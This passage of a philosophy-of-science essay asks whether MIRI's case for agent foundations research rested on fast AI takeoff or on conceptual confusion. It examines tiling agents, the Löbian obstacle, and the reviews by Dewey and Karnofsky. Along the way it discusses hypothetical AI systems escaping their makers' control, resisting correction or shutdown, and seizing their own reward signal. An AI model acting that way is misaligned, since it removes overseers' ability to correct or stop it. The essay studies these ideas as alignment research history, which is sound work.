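In *Liberal International Relations Theory*, Moravcsik (2003) still thought realism was degenerating, because realists had borrowed arguments from their rivals that no plausible realist core would allow. But he acknowledged that hard cores in this field are "thin" and do not by themselves define a single theory. He had also come to doubt that Lakatos's method gives scholars enough reason to be consistent, and suggested that Laudan might be a better guide.

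Much of this dispute was about which claims belonged to the core, and a critic or defender who decides that after seeing what changed can reach almost any verdict. The same could easily happen with agent foundations, whose supporters never published a list of the claims they would refuse to give up. It is safer to list the possible cores first and then ask what evidence would favour each.

### Three possible cores

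The programme behind agent foundations could have any of these at its centre:

1. People cannot align advanced AI without a better basic understanding of agency. Takeoff speed belongs to the protective belt.
2. AI will undergo a fast local takeoff. The need for this kind of mathematics follows from that.
3. The mathematics itself is what its supporters refuse to give up, and every reason for doing it belongs to the belt.

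If the need for understanding is the core, Lakatos would not object in principle to replacing an argument from takeoff with one from confusion. He would ask only whether the new argument adds anything. There may have been no replacement if the same people were already giving lack of understanding as their reason. The best evidence for this reading would be a text, written before fast takeoff lost favour, in which a supporter says the research would also be necessary in a slow takeoff. The way MIRI picked its problems also gives this reading some support. It asked what would remain unsolved with unlimited computing power, which is a way to find missing concepts and does not single out problems that matter only if takeoff is fast.

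This core is too thin, in Moravcsik's sense. Many people who work on "prosaic alignment" (aligning AI built with known methods such as deep learning) would agree that better understanding would help, so that claim cannot distinguish the programme from its rivals. The core has to include something they would dispute, for instance that the missing understanding concerns agency in general and that nobody will get it just by studying trained systems. With that claim included, the core runs a real risk of being wrong.

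If the core was instead fast local takeoff, anyone who gave it up left the programme, and anyone who continued the same mathematics for the sake of deconfusion started a new one. The switch could not count as degeneration, because only a series of theories with a common core can degenerate. But the new programme could not claim the old one's history. By Meehl's rule it would start with no credit from past successes, and Soares would have been wrong to call deconfusion a long-standing goal of MIRI's. To support this reading, a historian would look for supporters who defended fast takeoff against every objection while adjusting their other views, or who left the research when they stopped believing in fast takeoff. The problem of trusting a smarter successor does not support this reading, because it would arise in a slow sequence of successors as well as in the fast takeoff people often imagine,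 in which a machine keeps rewriting itself.

Supporters may also have kept believing in fast takeoff after they stopped arguing from it; their silence is only weak evidence that they changed their minds. If they did keep believing in it, the core would be intact, and the deconfusion case would be an extra argument for readers who did not share the forecast.

The complaint is harshest if the mathematics was the hard core, because every reason for doing it then looks disposable, to be replaced when it no longer works. Strictly, though, an activity cannot be a hard core, because it is neither true nor false and yields no predictions, whatever auxiliary assumptions are added. The claim "This mathematics is what aligning AI requires" could be a hard core, but it is only a more specific version of the claim about understanding.

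The suspicion that supporters of agent foundations valued the mathematics above any reason for doing it can still be tested. It implies that the problems will stay the same whatever reason people give for working on them, and that supporters will never name a result that would make them stop. MIRI's closure of its agent foundations team counts against this suspicion, since the institute would hardly have closed the team if it had valued the mathematics that much. Individual researchers are harder to judge, because those who continued elsewhere may have been convinced that the work was necessary or may simply have enjoyed it, and an outsider couldn't tell which.

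The more specific form of the claim about understanding is the best one to start from, because it is a proposition, its rivals would deny it, and it fits how MIRI chose its problems. Texts that made the research conditional on fast takeoff would be a reason to abandon this starting point. A premise belongs to the hard core if supporters of the research would stop recommending it without that premise, and to the protective belt if they would look for another premise instead.

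### What to leave out

Some of Lakatos's method has to be dropped when the thing under judgement is a recommendation.

The most important change concerns Vasquez's bet. A theory is empty if it fits every outcome, but a plan is good if it is worth following whatever happens. Someone who learns to swim because she might fall off a boat, and then sells the boat, may still have been right to learn. So the deconfusion case can be meant to hold for both fast and slow takeoff without being suspect for that reason. It would be suspect if it held for every possible result of the *research*, so that success counted as evidence that the approach works and failure as evidence that the confusion is worse than anyone had realised.

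Lakatos also let adherents of a programme decide to treat its core as irrefutable. Researchers may do this with their own time, but donors and colleagues have no duty to accept that decision. He also held that a programme should be rejected only when there is a better rival, a rule the Elmans used in 1995 to defend Waltz's theory. Supporters cannot use that rule to protect a recommendation to do research, which always has rivals because the same people could be doing something else.

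A new theory must keep whatever has not been refuted in the old one, but a new reason for doing research need not preserve the old reason. The fusion laboratory, for example, can drop its argument about oil. An astronomer can sometimes calculate how improbable a prediction is from the width of the sky, but with reasons for research we can only judge the improbability roughly.

Finally, judging the rationale for research doesn't settle whether the research is valuable, because people can do valuable work for a bad reason or get nowhere despite a good one.

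### The translated tests

The practice of judging a series over time still applies. Penn and Bauer similarly recommend adjusting research funding as a project proceeds instead of deciding the project's worth once. For a series of rationales, Lakatos's terms translate as follows.

| Lakatos's term | Meaning for a rationale | What does not qualify |
|---|---|---|
| Anomaly | A fact that makes the research look less worthwhile than supporters had claimed. A forecast they relied on fails, the work yields less than they led people to expect, or a rival approach succeeds where they had said it would fail. | A problem that is still unsolved within the time supporters had allowed for it |
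| Change in the belt | Supporters withdraw, add or replace a premise, so that different facts would now persuade them to stop. | A new name or a change of emphasis |
| Added content | The new premise commits supporters to something the old one left open, such as which problems to solve first or where other approaches will break down. | A claim so broad that rivals already accept it |
| Novel prediction | One of these commitments could turn out false, people who reject the rationale would expect it to, and supporters did not need the fact in order to frame the new premise. | The fact that prompted the change |
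| Positive heuristic | An earlier plan already leads towards the new premise. | A plan that supporters describe only afterwards |

A rationale changes progressively if the new premise adds content and some of its novel predictions come true. It degenerates if supporters keep changing its premises to deal with anomalies and the changes produce nothing else. One change is not enough to show degeneration, and a change that no anomaly prompted needs no defence.

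The fusion laboratory did meet an anomaly when the oil lasted, and it changed its protective belt. Plentiful oil would have ended its old argument but does not affect its new one, which is about climate change. The new argument carries a new risk, because a cheap way to capture carbon dioxide from chimneys would badly damage it but would not have mattered to people worried about running out of oil. The laboratory now has to predict, more or less, that countries will give up coal and gas and still want a steady source of power that they cannot get more cheaply elsewhere. If that prediction fails and the laboratory gives a third reason for studying the same hot gas, its donors should be harder to persuade.

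## What reasons were given before 2014?

Until 2013, MIRI was called the Singularity Institute, after the "singularity" that some writers expect once machines can improve themselves. As the name suggests, its early papers often discuss sudden takeoffs. They also say that people do not understand minds well enough to build one safely. Both defenders and critics of agent foundations can therefore find sentences to quote, so it matters what each sentence was meant to justify.

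### Speed and confusion from 2006 to 2012

The best-known early text is Yudkowsky's chapter for a book on global catastrophes. Yudkowsky (2006) opens the draft by saying that by far the greatest danger of AI is that people "conclude too early that they understand it". The published version, *Artificial intelligence as a positive and negative factor in global risk* (Yudkowsky, 2008), kept this theme. So a worry about confusion was in print ten years before MIRI had a word for it. But it was a warning about overconfidence, and a reader could accept it without concluding that anyone should study mathematical logic.

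The chapter also argues that an AI might become more intelligent extremely fast, because it could improve the program that does the improving. Yudkowsky concluded that, if such a jump is possible, a safety method cannot rely on the programmers being able to watch the AI, rewrite it or overpower it against its will. He added that nobody should rely on those things anyway.

He gave three reasons for assuming that the jumps could be very large. It was the cautious assumption, it discouraged people from building AI they did not really understand, and he thought such jumps were probable. The second is an odd reason to give for a forecast. It suggests that he was using the forecast partly to make people take understanding seriously, which fits the view that understanding was the core of the programme. But he also believed the forecast. He considered the opposite case too, and wrote that wherever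 slow improvement was the more dangerous possibility, a plan should still work if an AI stayed near human level for years.

In late 2008 Hanson and Yudkowsky argued online about whether AIs would improve themselves this quickly. Hanson argued from economic history that farming and industry had each made growth much faster, but other people copied and traded the new methods, and no single group of inventors took over the world. Yudkowsky thought an AI that rewrites itself would be different, because each gain makes it better at finding the next one and it need not share any of them. They debated again in 2011, and in 2013 Yudkowsky restated his side in the report *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, where he asked how much further improvement a given gain in intelligence makes possible. Self-improvement would accelerate if each gain led to a larger one, and die out if each led to a much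 smaller one.

The institute described its own purpose in similar terms in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, where Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues wrote that it aimed to reduce the risk of a catastrophe from an "intelligence explosion". This was the mathematician I. J. Good's 1965 term for what happens when machines become smart enough to make themselves smarter. The paper is good evidence that the institute existed because of concern about fast takeoff, but weaker evidence about why it chose particular mathematical problems, since someone who feared an intelligence explosion could also have lobbied governments or tried to slow AI down.

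In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute* (2012), Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, challenged the technical work. He suggested that programmers could build AI as a tool that would work out an answer and display it, as a mapping program displays a route but leaves the driving to someone else. A theory of how to give goals to an independent agent might then be irrelevant. Yudkowsky replied that the mapping program works because its makers can say exactly what a good route is. A machine that planned how to cure a disease would need a specification of which side effects people cared about before it could warn them, and nobody knew how to write one. This reply does not depend on takeoff speed. It resembles the later puzzle about maximising diamond, in which the programmer also cannot say exactly what she wants.

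### From a fast takeoff to a demand for proof

The takeoff case already assumes that one project will outrun everyone else and that an AI with the wrong goals will resist correction. To get from there to mathematical logic, one needs a further argument about self-improvement:

1. The AI rewrites its own program, and each improved version does so again.
2. The rewrites soon become too fast, too numerous and too difficult for people to check.
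3. If one of them damages the AI's goals, nobody can restore the old ones afterwards.
4. The original goals must therefore survive every rewrite without human help.
5. This requires a method of approving rewrites whose errors do not add up over a very long series.

The last step is arithmetic. Suppose that each rewrite independently has a one-in-a-million chance, *p*, of ruining the goals. The goals then survive *n* rewrites with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is about 99.9 per cent after a thousand rewrites, 37 per cent after a million, and 1 in 22,000 after ten million.

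In announcing the 2013 paper *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, Yudkowsky argued that statistical tests were unsuitable for changes that could cause a catastrophe, such as changes to the code that interprets the AI's goals. Testing is a poor way to get the risk low enough, because someone would need about three million trials without a failure to be 95 per cent confident that a kind of rewrite fails less than once in a million times.

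With proofs, the risk does not grow with each rewrite. If the axioms are true, so is everything that follows from them, whether the AI proves ten theorems or ten billion. The axioms might be false, but that is a single risk. Yudkowsky called absolute safety a chimera and denied that he was seeking it. He thought proof suited the early stages of self-improvement because the AI would be changing code on a computer chip, and a chip is far more predictable than the outside world.

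This argument depends on how many times an AI rewrites itself without anyone being able to check and undo the changes, and only indirectly on how long the rewrites take. If an AI rewrote itself once a year and people inspected it thoroughly each time, there would be little reason to demand proofs. But there would be reason to demand them even in a slow takeoff if companies let their systems design the next generation and stopped looking closely at the results. A fast takeoff is the clearest case because nobody would have time to check.

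### The Löbian obstacle

Yudkowsky wrote the tiling paper with Marcello Herreshoff, and they refined it at workshops with Paul Christiano and Mihaly Barasz. An agent "tiles" if it approves of building a successor much like itself, with the same goals, which can then do the same, like tiles repeating across a floor. They wanted to know whether an agent that relies on proof could tile. The simplest such agent runs into a difficulty they named the Löbian obstacle.

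Imagine an agent that does its reasoning in a formal theory T, which is a set of axioms and rules strong enough for ordinary arithmetic. The agent takes an action only if it can prove in T that the action is safe. It is now thinking of handing over to a faster successor, which would use the same theory and follow the same rule. Since it cannot check a smarter successor's future actions one by one, it tries to approve them all together:

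1. The successor will take an action only if it has proved in T that the action is safe.
2. So if the successor takes an action, there is a proof in T that the action is safe.
3. So the action is safe.

To a human reader this looks unobjectionable. The trouble is in the last step, where the agent assumes that whatever T proves is true. Write φ for "this action is safe" and □φ for "there is a proof of φ in T". The agent must then prove, inside T, that

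□φ → φ

In 1955 the logician Martin Löb showed that T can prove this only when it can already prove φ. The agent can therefore trust the successor's proof that an action is safe only if the agent could have proved it safe without the successor. This defeats the purpose, because the agent would again have to examine each action in advance.

The agent cannot solve this problem by adding an axiom that everything provable in the strengthened theory is true. The axiom would cover every statement, including "0 = 1", so by Löb's theorem the new theory would prove that 0 = 1. A theory that proves a contradiction proves everything, including that every possible action is safe.

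The agent can avoid this obstacle by accepting a successor that uses a weaker theory. If T₁ is the theory T₀ plus the assumption that whatever T₀ proves is true, an agent using T₁ can trust a successor that uses T₀. For a chain of a hundred successors, the first agent would need T₁₀₀, the next would use T₉₉, and so on. Each machine can prove less than the one that built it, which is the opposite of self-improvement, and the last cannot approve any successor. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found technical ways around the obstacle, but they said these only partly addressed the underlying puzzle.

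This seemed urgent to people who expected a fast takeoff. They had turned to proof because it was the only method whose errors would not accumulate, and then found that a straightforward proof-based agent could not approve even an exact copy of itself.

The obstacle looks less fundamental now. According to *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025), Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that it does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities. He did not show that such agents would keep their properties from one generation to the next, but Demski and colleagues sketch some results of that kind for agents that maximise expected utility.

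Yudkowsky knew in 2013 that logic was a poor model of how a real AI would think. Unlike a logical proof, a probable conclusion can become improbable when the agent learns something new. He presented the extension to probabilistic agents as an open problem, along with another about agents with limited time to think.

### Was the paper meant to reduce confusion?

*Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* was so far from realistic AI that Yudkowsky had to explain why it mattered. He used the comparison with chess that MIRI was still using in 2015. He wrote that someone who cannot say how to play perfect chess even with infinite computing power must be "confused" about the rules or about what playing involves. Describing a player with infinite computing power would be "substantial and useful conceptual progress". He acknowledged that nobody could be sure the same was true of self-modifying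 AI.

The announcement contains both lines of thought. The argument about accumulating errors explains why he was using proofs. The comparison with chess explains why a puzzle about impossibly simple agents was worth solving, and the strength of that explanation doesn't depend on how fast takeoff is. But the puzzle he picked was about self-modification, which he cared about so much largely because he expected an intelligence explosion.

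A critic in the comments asked why this model was more relevant than others, such as treating a self-improving AI as something like the Chinese economy, or as a chess program that adjusts how it evaluates positions. The critic argued that if there were ten billion models about as likely as this one, work on any one of them would almost certainly be wasted. The critic thought it better to spread rationality and concern for global welfare, and perhaps to wait until people knew what advanced AI would look like.

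Yudkowsky answered that he would welcome a paper on an economy that builds another economy while preserving its basic prices. He wanted an attempt precise enough for people to see what was wrong with it. His example was AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent with unlimited computing power. He thought AIXI had been valuable because it let people state their objections exactly, for instance that such an agent would seize control of its own reward signal. If somebody listed five important properties that the tiling agents lacked, he would consider the paper worth the effort.

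This is very close to what MIRI later called deconfusion. Its weakness, as a sceptic would expect, is that a formalism counts as a success whether it works or fails instructively. Yudkowsky anticipated this suspicion and denied that he was hedging against disappointment. The standard is still not quite empty, because people could learn nothing from a failed formalism, or learn only about formal logic and nothing about AI, which was roughly what the critic expected.

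Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's executive director, put the same idea more generally in *From Philosophy to Math to Engineering* (2013). Philosophers had argued for centuries about how people can learn what causes what, until Judea Pearl and others turned much of the question into mathematics, which engineers then turned into software. Muehlhauser hoped that problems about safe AI would follow the same path. He said that researchers had formalized toy versions of the self-modification problem to gain insight, but that this did not mean they had solved even those small pieces. He also warned that people are much better at turning mathematics into engineering than at turning philosophy into mathematics without leaving something out.

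### The plan to build it themselves

Wei Dai, an early contributor to decision theory, remembers a more practical purpose. In *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* (2025), he says that MIRI planned around 2013 to build a world-altering "Friendly AI", its term for a superintelligence with good goals. If he is right, the mathematics was preparation for an AI that MIRI, or a very similar group, intended to build and run.

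One piece of evidence is a 2013 statement that Yudkowsky usually talked about MIRI, "or at least, a functional equivalent", creating Friendly AI. Dai also cites his objections to the plan from as early as 2004, when he suggested that the institute publicise the dangers of AI and look into making people more intelligent.

People discussed such a project at the time. In *Outside View(s) and MIRI's FAI Endgame* (2013), Dai quoted Carl Shulman, a researcher close to the institute, on how a small team could avoid disaster. Shulman expected a good team to adopt "very high standards of proof" and to abandon any design it could not show to be safe. Dai doubted that any team could meet those standards. An AI's design would rest on assumptions about ethics, decisions and knowledge, which might be permanent, and philosophers had almost never agreed on such questions. He worried more that Yudkowsky would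 answer them wrongly without noticing than that he would fail to answer them.

Yudkowsky replied that the true answers should fit on a page or less "once all confusion is dispelled". This is another early appeal to confusion, and it is more optimistic than MIRI's later ones. He wrote as if a few talented people might clear up the confusion in time to build the machine.

Another commenter did not see why a fast intelligence explosion would force anyone to solve hard philosophical problems beforehand, since people often accomplish things they cannot formally define. They might, for example, build an AI that left its owners in control and let them work out the difficult questions later. This is a serious objection to the takeoff case. Even if a fast takeoff means that developers must get things right beforehand, the case still needs a reason to think that theory will help them do so, and a claim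 about confusion supplies one.

People disagree about how far MIRI really planned to build the AI itself. Dai first wrote that the institute meant its AI "to take over the world", but softened the phrase after discussing it with Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, and Jessica Taylor, a former MIRI researcher. Habryka, who had spent time with MIRI researchers for about a decade, remembered that they wanted to make technical progress on alignment, build a public research field and improve the judgement of people who would make important decisions about AI. After rereading the old discussions, he found it more plausible that building the AI directly had been a real option, though he pointed out that Yudkowsky had been openly uncertain about it.

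In 2026 Dai repeated the charge in a comment on a history of the field by the AI researcher Richard Ngo. Dai wrote that MIRI had planned to build a self-improving Friendly AI with a small team, possibly including only one philosopher, and that donors who gave it more money in 2016 would have been paying for the attempt. Ngo asked for evidence that the plan had lasted until 2016. Dai answered that he could find no clear retraction until much later, and that Taylor, who worked at MIRI from 2015 to 2017, had told him MIRI was recruiting for a serious push towards advanced AI. He granted that by 2016 MIRI was moving towards a more limited machine for a specific task.

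Ngo suspected that Dai was overstating how central building an AI had been to MIRI's strategy. He also thought the plan would have failed gracefully, because its first step was to solve agent foundations. If the researchers failed at that step, they would have nothing dangerous to switch on, and if they succeeded, they would understand agency far better and could reconsider what to do next.

There is fairly good evidence that Yudkowsky expected MIRI or something like it to build the machine, at least until about 2013. The evidence that he still expected this in 2016 is mostly one person's recollection of what another told him. MIRI's day-to-day work in 2013 does not settle the question. According to notes from Open Philanthropy (2013) of a conversation about MIRI's strategy that October, Yudkowsky's next task was to describe open problems in Friendly AI as quickly as possible, perhaps first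 on Facebook. That would be an unlikely first step for a secret engineering project, but it might be a way to recruit mathematicians for one.

The plan also depended more on a local takeoff than the mathematics did. A dozen people could hope to determine the future only if one small project could get ahead of all the large ones. If progress came instead from many companies with enormous budgets, MIRI would have had to give up the plan, but the problem of what makes a successor trustworthy would have remained.

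### Reading old texts with a new word in mind

Yudkowsky wrote hundreds of essays about how people think badly, and it is easy to find passages about confusion in them. Few of those passages would read as a case for agent foundations if MIRI had not adopted the word "deconfusion" in 2018. The 2006 warning about overconfidence is weak evidence for the same reason. The tiling announcement is better evidence, because in it Yudkowsky explained to sceptical readers why this particular research was worth doing, and he appealed to conceptual progress five years before MIRI announced it as a goal.

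Hindsight can also distort the record in the other direction, by making an unstated premise look unnecessary. Dai remarks in *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* that something everyone on LessWrong knew twelve years earlier now takes hard searching to establish. People seldom write down what their readers already believe. If nearly everyone around the institute expected a fast takeoff, researchers there had little reason to repeat that premise with every theorem, and they may have relied on it even in technical passages that don't mention it.

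MIRI's defenders would have much stronger evidence if a supporter had said before 2014 that the research would be needed even in a slow takeoff. Yudkowsky's remark about an AI that lingers near human level comes closest, but it concerns safety plans in general. The early texts refute the charge that MIRI invented the argument from confusion after its forecasts ran into trouble. They also weaken the claim that takeoff never influenced which problems MIRI chose, since Yudkowsky's reasons for wanting proofs about self-rewriting machines came directly from the scenario in which nobody could correct such a machine.

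## What did MIRI's texts of 2014 to 2018 say about takeoff speed?

Between 2014 and 2018 MIRI published its fullest explanations of why anyone should work on agent foundations. Nobody at MIRI seems to have written exactly what a defender would like to find there, that the world needs this research even if takeoff is slow. But its researchers had to persuade donors and academics who did not already agree with them, and the reasons they chose are better evidence than anyone's later recollection.

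Remarks about time in these texts can concern when AI arrives, how fast it takes off, or whether people get a second chance if it goes wrong. The one-try premise is the claim that they don't. People often infer it from a fast takeoff, but it would also hold if a system gained control slowly without anyone noticing.

### One agenda, two versions

Soares and Fallenstein's agenda exists in two versions, which treat takeoff differently. MIRI announced the first, "Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests", on 23 December 2014 in *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014). Soares and Fallenstein later revised it and retitled it "Agent Foundations", but kept the report number. The revision had become a book chapter by June 2017, according to the Future of Life Institute's *MIRI's June 2017 Newsletter* (2017). The change is easy to miss because in 2018 MIRI used the later title for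 its first agenda of 2014.

In the original, Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*, used the intelligence explosion to explain how they had chosen their problems:

1. People do not have to design a superintelligence from scratch, because smarter-than-human systems may do much of the work along the way.
2. A sufficiently intelligent machine might set off an intelligence explosion. The philosopher Nick Bostrom thought this especially likely if the machine could acquire hardware, design new hardware or improve its software.
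3. People should therefore concentrate on the research that they cannot safely leave to such machines.

In the revision, Soares and Fallenstein moved the intelligence explosion to a footnote. They now based the same rule on a milder expectation, that AI systems which rival humans at science will be able to take over some of the work of computer scientists. They made a similar change to their reason for preferring tools for alignment to tools for AI in general. Originally they feared that people might learn enough to "spark an intelligence explosion" before having the theory to align the result. In the revision, they feared that people might "design generally intelligent AI systems" before having that theory.

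A critic could say that this shows the suspected switch of reasons partway through. The date of the revision would help settle this, but it is uncertain. MIRI's web page for the agenda has the later title above a bibliography that runs to January 2015, though MIRI could have changed the title afterwards. If Soares and Fallenstein revised the text early in 2015, they can hardly have been reacting to doubts about fast takeoff that spread later.

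The edit also counts against the idea that the argument depended on an intelligence explosion. Soares and Fallenstein removed the explosion from the main text but still recommended the same six topics for nearly the same reasons, which places the explosion in the protective belt. But they may simply have been rewriting for a more sceptical audience. They had first written that "Barring catastrophe, it seems clear" that AI will reach human level, and they changed this to a sentence beginning "If progress in artificial intelligence continues unabated".

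They kept the idea of self-improvement in the revised text, and still thought it likely that people would build generally intelligent systems that "go on to create or attain superintelligence". If a system became superintelligent by rewriting itself, they argued, its effect on the world would depend entirely on how well the original system had reasoned about the changes. They gave no speed for this process, but the word "entirely" leaves little room for people to intervene partway through.

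In the introduction that MIRI posted in December 2014, Soares and Fallenstein called a solid theoretical understanding "necessary" for confidence that an agent is aligned. In later copies the word is "important". Though also small, this edit may matter more than the footnote, because a reader could accept the weaker claim and still fund something else.

When Soares and Fallenstein explained why work should start so early, they wrote about the arrival of advanced AI. In the first version they asked readers to imagine the chagrin if, in a few decades, people urgently needed a mature theory of correctable AI and the field had not moved. They thought it wiser to begin now than to work out all the theory "at the last minute". In the revision they added that aligned systems have theoretical prerequisites which misaligned ones lack, so developers could build a superintelligence without coming across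 the theory needed to make it safe. This is already one of the premises of the deconfusion case. On MIRI's web page, they also justified working on basic concepts by how little anyone knew about the design of future systems.

They called mistakes in early systems inevitable and did not assume that the first system had to be perfect. They asked how to build an agent that would cooperate while its programmers improved it. Programmers can correct an ordinary AI system by shutting it down and editing its code. A superintelligent one might acquire new hardware, alter its software or create other agents to work for it, and most goals would give it a reason to resist correction. People would therefore have many chances to correct everything except the system's willingness to be corrected. This is a limited form of the one-try premise, and it depends more on what the system can do and wants to do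 than on how quickly it became capable.

### "How quickly" in 2015

Soares became MIRI's executive director in June 2015, so he was speaking for the institute when he wrote "MIRI's Approach" that summer. He said that MIRI did not "make strong claims about exactly how quickly we expect AI systems to attain superintelligence". If he meant takeoff, this is very close to the statement defenders need.

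He may have meant arrival. He was declining to predict the year in which superintelligence would exist if "how quickly" counts from 2015, or takeoff speed if it counts from the moment when there are AI systems of roughly human ability. Later in the post he wrote twice that the research would be useful however long it took to create smarter-than-human machines, which suggests that he had arrival in mind throughout. But the sentence is about AI *systems* attaining superintelligence, as if the systems existed first and became superintelligent afterwards. Soares and Fallenstein had used "attain" in this way in the agenda, for a system that becomes superintelligent by modifying itself.

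In the next sentence, which begins with "Rather", Soares wrote that instead of relying on claims about speed, MIRI chose its problems by asking what it could not solve even if the challenge were far simpler. On the takeoff reading, he was saying that takeoff speed did not determine MIRI's choice of problems. On the arrival reading, he left takeoff out of his account of that choice, where it would have been natural to mention it. Either reading is awkward for the view that the takeoff case was the main reason for the research. However, Soares could decline to make *strong* claims about *exactly* how quickly something would happen and still expect it to happen fast.

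He also had a general reason not to rely on forecasts. People are bad at predicting long-term trends in technology, he wrote, but fairly good at laying theoretical foundations decades before anyone needs them. Alan Turing and Alonzo Church worked out what machines can compute before there were computers. Mathematicians reasoning about chance ran into paradoxes for centuries before Andrey Kolmogorov put probability on firm foundations. These examples are good evidence that early theoretical work can succeed, but much weaker evidence of how often it does, because people remember the foundations that later engineers used and forget the others.

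Soares then argued that "trial and error alone won't cut it" for a superintelligent agent, and that designers would want unusually high confidence in its safety before beginning online testing. His evidence was an evolved circuit that became a radio, a result that tests on a simulated board would have missed. Testers would have more time in a slow takeoff, but more time would not be enough for them to identify what they had left out.

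It would, however, let them learn from surprises. Bird and Layzell's circuit did something unforeseen but harmless, and researchers have known since then that such things happen. Testing would fail in the way Soares feared only if the surprises that matter were too damaging to learn from or came too close together. Soares relied on the first possibility and did not discuss the second.

### What the chess comparison can prove

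The agenda and the 2015 post both rely mainly on a comparison with chess to show that researchers lack concepts as well as computing power. When Poe denied that a machine could play chess, he knew of Charles Babbage's plans for a calculating engine, but a faster engine would not have shown him his mistake.

Poe did not have the idea of a game tree. A program can build one by listing every legal move, every reply to each move, and so on until each line ends in a win, a loss or a draw, and can then work backwards. A position is a win for the player to move if at least one move leads to a position that is lost for the opponent. In principle this gives every position an exact value. A practical shortcut, such as counting the pieces on each side, is useful so far as it estimates that value. Soares and Fallenstein wrote that it would be quite difficult to justify confidence in such a shortcut without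 first understanding the tree.

The chess comparison doesn't depend on how fast chess programs improved. Chess programmers who could not justify their confidence in a shortcut could still test it by playing a few hundred games. Justified confidence is worth years of theoretical work only where learning from experience would do too much harm. Soares and Fallenstein granted that engineers have often built things before anyone had a theory of them, and claimed only that theory must come first in safety-critical work, "where mistakes can put lives at risk". So the chess comparison supports the claim about confusion, but the urgency comes from the stakes.

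They also wrote that people need to understand both exactly what problem a system is supposed to solve and why the particular system they have built will solve it. Theorists can work on the first question now, but the second has to wait until there are practical smarter-than-human systems to explain. On this view, agent foundations was never supposed to be enough by itself, and the remaining work would fall in the period that a fast takeoff would cut short.

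### What outsiders heard in 2016 and 2017

Soares (2017), in *Ensuring Smarter-than-human Intelligence Has a Positive Outcome*, introduced AI alignment to an audience at Google, inspired by Yudkowsky's 2016 talk "AI Alignment: Why It's Hard, and Where to Start". He began with simple ideas that go wrong, using the examples of filling a cauldron and giving a machine a suspend button. The second example resembles the agenda's puzzle about shutdown. No heading in his outline mentions takeoff, but this is only weak evidence that he left it out, since sections with headings like "Four key propositions" and "Fundamental difficulties" could discuss it.

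Journalists who wrote about the agenda at the time also discussed when superintelligence might arrive. Marquart (2017), in *Aligning Superintelligence With Human Interests*, reported that it might be decades away and quoted Fallenstein's view that it was nevertheless "prudent" to begin work.

According to MIRI's *February 2017 Newsletter* (2017), Jessica Taylor had written up the "key motivations" for highly reliable agent design. Taylor herself promised only her understanding of some of the motivations, after conversations with Soares and the Oxford researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt. She distinguished between reasoning that a system does in a way its designers understand and the further reasoning this produces, which by default they do not understand. AlphaGo's designers, whose program had beaten one of the world's best Go players the year before, understood its search procedure and training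 method but not, step by step, what its trained networks had learned to do.

The distinction is about what designers understand, and it applies however long a system takes to build. Speed came up in the comments on her post, where one reader expected the poorly understood kind of reasoning to be much better at rapidly improving AI algorithms. If so, designers who insisted on understanding their systems might fall behind those who did not.

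The most searching outside inquiry came later in 2017 from Daniel Dewey, who led the grantmaker Open Philanthropy's work on technical AI safety. He had talked to MIRI's researchers many times about why they thought this work so important, and often came away without a crisp reason. He and his colleagues spent more than 100 hours trying to write down a detailed case. The results did not seem to capture MIRI's views very well, and they did not persuade Open Philanthropy's staff. Dewey fell back on a simpler argument, in words that were partly his and partly Karnofsky's:

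1. Advanced AI will have a huge effect on the world, and there are many plausible systems in which people could not intervene once the system was capable enough.
2. Designers who have no satisfying description of how an AI should reason and make decisions will probably make many mistakes.
3. Even minor mistakes in the design are likely to cause catastrophic misalignment.
4. Designers who want to avoid a catastrophe should therefore begin by getting such a description.

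The first premise includes the one-try premise, and none of the premises mentions takeoff speed. If MIRI's researchers had privately been relying on a fast takeoff, 100 hours of work on their reasons should have revealed it, especially since Karnofsky had been arguing with them since 2012. Everyone involved may still have taken a fast takeoff for granted, and so thought it obvious that people would be unable to intervene.

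Soares called this a decent summary but corrected the claim about minor mistakes. He expected any large piece of software to contain many trivial flaws, and did not think anyone had to prove an advanced AI safe before running it. He worried about decisions that look small early in a design and later make the system extremely hard to align. He compared them to the way the designers of the C programming language chose to mark the end of a piece of text in the early 1970s, which was still causing security holes decades later.

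Even a serious flaw, he went on, would probably not cause a catastrophe. Most likely the system would fail to work, or its developers would easily see that it was misaligned. If a careful team asked him how its project would fail, one of the two likeliest answers was that it would notice the misalignment and be unable to fix it "in any reasonable amount of time". (The other was that it would never manage to build advanced AI at all.)

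This is very different from the takeoff case, in which a system escapes its makers' control before they can find its faults. Soares's developers find the fault and keep control, but they are stuck because they lack ideas that nobody can develop from scratch late in a project. Time still matters to them, presumably because they cannot wait forever while others press on with less careful designs, but it runs out before anyone deploys the system.

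Dewey put the chance that a mature theory of this kind would significantly help people build aligned AI at about 10 per cent. He expected researchers to do better by training systems to reason in ways that people approve of. One of his arguments does depend on how AI develops. He wrote that if missing theory leaves designers open to problems they have not thought of, some of those problems will probably show up in earlier and weaker systems, where researchers can notice them and see that they need the theory. He granted that certain failures would appear only in very capable systems, and that the early warnings might be too rare or come too late.

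For someone who believed the argument from fast takeoff, the obvious reply was that there would be no such period of useful warnings. Soares did not say this in his comments on the review. He wrote instead about why general understanding helps with many kinds of failure at once. He had warned that he was giving only quick responses to some of Dewey's points, so the omission does not prove much, but an argument from fast takeoff would have been most useful to him here.

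### The wording of the 2018 update

*On MIRI's new research directions* (Bensinger 2018), posted on 22 November, shared the update in which MIRI set out the deconfusion case. The update carries Soares's name, but he explained in a footnote that several staff members had written it together and that he endorsed the result. The statement that resolving confusions had been the goal "for many years" was therefore the institute's account of its own goal as well as Soares's.

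The word "deconfusion" does not appear in either version of the agenda or in the 2015 post. The closest wording is in a comment under the post, where Soares told Cannell that the method's difficulties might "highlight places where we're still confused". In 2018 he introduced the word as his name for an idea, so he expected it to be new to readers, though Salamon's remark shows that his colleagues were already using it. The 2015 post makes a similar argument to the 2018 update, but it should not be cited as an early use of the term.

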